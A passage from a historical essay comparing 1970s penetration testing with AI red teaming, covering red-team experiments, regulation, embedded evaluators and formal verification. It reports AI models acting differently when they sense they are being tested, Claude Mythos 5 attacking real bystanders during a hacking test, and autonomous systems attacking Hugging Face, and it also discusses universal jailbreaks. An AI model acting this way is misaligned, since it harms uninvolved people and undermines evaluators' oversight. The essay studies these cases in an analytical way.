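In *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (Hunt, 2012), the historian Edward Hunt argues that government penetration testing also taught the United States how to attack computer systems. He credits the Defense Department with driving the development of sophisticated penetration methods. Its analysts became expert by testing time-sharing systems, and American intelligence agencies eventually used such techniques against other countries. William & Mary's *In Cyberwars, U.S. equal parts problem, solution* reports his further claim that journalists in the 1980s worried about teenage hackers partly because they relied on defense officials, who did not mention their own department's offensive operations.

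The argument is plausible because the skills overlap. A spy could have planted Karger and Schell's trap door in much the same way as they did. But Hunt's examples do not all show that the testing led to the attacks. One is the CIA's reported sabotage of a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, and it is disputed whether the resulting explosion happened. Another is Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. It shows that the United States had become very good at attacking computers, but by then Stuxnet's designers could have learned from decades of published research and real intrusions as well as from the old penetration studies.

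## Red teaming of AI models, 2018 to 2026

AI researchers openly took the term "red team" from soldiers and computer security specialists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI, described red teaming as a common tool in "cybersecurity and military practice" and asked what AI researchers could learn from the history of such exercises. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, and dozens of others then published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which recommended that every organisation developing AI run red team exercises on its own systems and share its methods. They warned that existing approaches were insufficient for AI.

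According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 out of existing red teaming work. The team first looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool image classifiers and similar models, and later moved on to chatbots.

AI researchers rarely mention tiger teams. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) is an exception, but it places them in the 1990s, about twenty years after the Anderson report used the phrase. There is good evidence that AI developers borrowed from red teams, but very little that they borrowed directly from tiger teams. Any influence from the break-ins of the 1970s probably reached them through the penetration testers who worked in between.

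Papers disagree about how much of its method AI red teaming took from computer security along with the name. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of security red teaming, but it also cites a literature review in which no security red team reported exploiting an AI component, so security and AI red teams seem to have worked fairly separately. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) is more cautious and finds a "family resemblance" between the two fields' vocabularies, such as Google's description of its AI red team as "ethical hackers".

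### An early experiment

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They hired 324 American crowdworkers to try to get a model to say something harmful in conversations on any topic the workers liked. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker continued from the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attempt's success on a five-point scale. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks.

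They compared models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four levels of protection:

- a plain language model
- the same model with written instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model that drafted 16 replies, from which a second model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained with human feedback to prefer harmless replies.

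The models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the others showed no clear trend. Written instructions helped surprisingly little. Models that picked from 16 drafts were the hardest to attack overall, though partly because they tended to evade the question.

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what a few dozen people thought of trying, a limitation the Anderson panel would have recognised. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, whereas Karger and Schell could tell whether they had overwritten protected memory. The experiment is better evidence of which protections worked better against these workers than of how any of the models would fare against an expert.

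### A hundred products at Microsoft

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, for each operation the team records the system under test, the person who might cause the harm, the techniques they would use, the weakness that lets them succeed, and the result. These records resemble the flaw sheets that Weissman's testers filled in, except that the person causing the harm can be an ordinary user who stumbles on a failure as well as an attacker.

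In one case study, the team got around the safety training of a model that accepts images. In another, it examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, and in a third, whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women at work. The last two involve no attack and are more like the work of Williams's engineers, who looked for faults in a spacecraft, than like a break-in.

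Another case would have been familiar to a penetration tester of any period. A video-processing product relied on an outdated software component that an attacker could have used to reach resources inside the company's network. A team that tested only the AI model would have missed this flaw. Penetration testers would also have recognized Microsoft's advice that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, since a real intruder will use whatever method is easiest.

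Microsoft selected these cases from its own products, and its eight lessons are the team's judgement rather than measurements. Neither shows how often the team finds serious flaws or how many it misses. Weissman's estimates of flaws per tester were rough, but they gave a client some idea of what a study would find.

### The definition becomes law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In 2020, Brundage's group had defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. The wording is so similar that the order's drafters almost certainly worked from the earlier text or something derived from it. They broadened what counts as a flaw to include discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable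 system behaviors".

The order told companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red teaming to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, now a voluntary commitment at the federal level, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was one of the signatories. Some states have passed their own laws on frontier AI.

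Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act sets no pass mark for the testing, and in this respect it is weaker than the Orange Book, which tied penetration testing to a rating that a manufacturer could fail to get.

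### What outside evaluators may publish

OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests usually came shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing the finished model. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits if companies accept its argument, but the example does support the argument.

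In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ in detail. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

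| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | six people | six people for four months | six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
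| Further limits | no veto over findings | nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but these terms fall short of that, as Transluce says of its own pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors may ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not already approved.

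Karger and Schell complained that reports of penetration studies were suppressed. The new evaluators have some protection against this, because they can tell readers when something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

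In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

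Much of this work is review rather than red teaming. METR was checking a developer's evidence and reasoning, so its job was more like Phillips's review of North American Aviation, although Phillips was acting for the customer. Phillips's findings apparently never reached NASA's administrator. Transluce has tried to avoid the same problem by sending its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

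### How a model differs from a time-sharing system

The Anderson panel's two main objections to tiger teams apply almost unchanged to AI red teams: results depend on the testers, and testing cannot show that a system has no flaws. The UK government reported in late 2025 that its AI Security Institute (AISI) had got around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

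A 40-fold increase is much better than the Anderson panel expected from repairing known flaws. But it measures how long one skilled team took to find a universal jailbreak, and once someone shares one, others can use it without repeating the search.

Testers of AI models also face difficulties that testers in the 1970s did not. The military could state its main rule about classified files in a sentence, but nobody has stated as precisely what a chatbot must not say. A chemistry answer may be fine for a student and dangerous for someone else, so testers can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it failed.

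A model's failures also depend partly on chance, because most products choose each word with some randomness. The Multics argument validator failed every time somebody gave it the right addresses, whereas a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand attempts without a failure therefore give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce 3,000 failures.

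Karger and Schell's hardware tester supports the same kind of calculation, with the same limitation. The figure applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

AI models are also harder to repair. MIT closed the Multics hole by forbidding one kind of address. A model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, and no engineer can point to the few that produced a bad answer and correct them. Developers can train the model further or add filters, which they can patch like other software. Further training may change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so Weissman's view that a repaired system needs the whole test again applies even more strongly to AI models.

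Finally, a model may behave differently because it appears to be under test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering this need not change anything, but in its own audit, which examined the model's internal workings, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to some concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether that awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

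An incident at AISI in July 2026 suggests that a model's belief that its situation is not real can make its behaviour worse, not only better. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its reasoning, the model often treated the targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

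The closest 1970s parallel to a model that behaves differently when tested was the trap door, which someone had to plant deliberately. A model can develop this behavior without anyone intending it, and nobody knows in advance which cues will trigger it.

### "Security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) argues that red teaming can be useful, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to theatre. Companies use the term for such different activities that saying they "red teamed" a model conveys little. The paper proposes questions that a team should answer, such as which threat it is probing, which vulnerability it is looking for and what would count as success. Majumdar and colleagues add that testing is only a performance unless somebody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. They also want teams to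 question a product's design before anyone builds it.

Microsoft's team accepts part of this scepticism. It replies that red teaming should imitate real attacks on whole products, which benchmarks do not do, and that the work will never be complete. Repeated rounds of attack and repair are meant to make an attack more expensive, not impossible. Weissman defended penetration studies in much the same way.

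This is a good defence of the practice, and AISI's rising times are some evidence that safeguards are getting harder to beat. It is a weak defence of companies that announce a red team exercise without giving its scope or results. The critics are right about those announcements, and they are mostly asking for the documentation that security testers have long regarded as the point of a penetration study.

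### Proof, fifty years on

For decades, the proofs of security that Schell wanted required too much work to be practical for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, fixing some bugs along the way. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with a company called Theorem, so a group named for attacking systems is now working on proofs, the alternative to such attacks.

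EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The article reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, so a hardware fault like the one Karger and Schell found at MIT could still invalidate them.

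The proofs cover the compiled code that the machine runs. This removes one of Karger and Schell's worries, because the proof would fail if the compiler inserted a memory error. But a proof establishes only the specified property, and a trap door that let its author in without crashing anything would still satisfy these specifications.

That limitation is far more serious for an AI model. The program that runs a model is ordinary code, so Claude or a human could in principle prove that it does its arithmetic correctly and never crashes, but the model could still give someone dangerous instructions. Ruling that out would require a proof about how billions of parameters respond to every possible input. The proof would first need a formal definition of "dangerous" that covers every conversation, which nobody has.

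Proofs can do more for the software around a model than for the model itself. An AI agent that can run programs needs a check on which files and networks it may reach. A reference monitor in Anderson's sense, small enough to verify, could do this. It could reliably stop an agent from opening a forbidden file, but if the agent has permission to send email, the monitor would not stop it from sending a fraudulent message.
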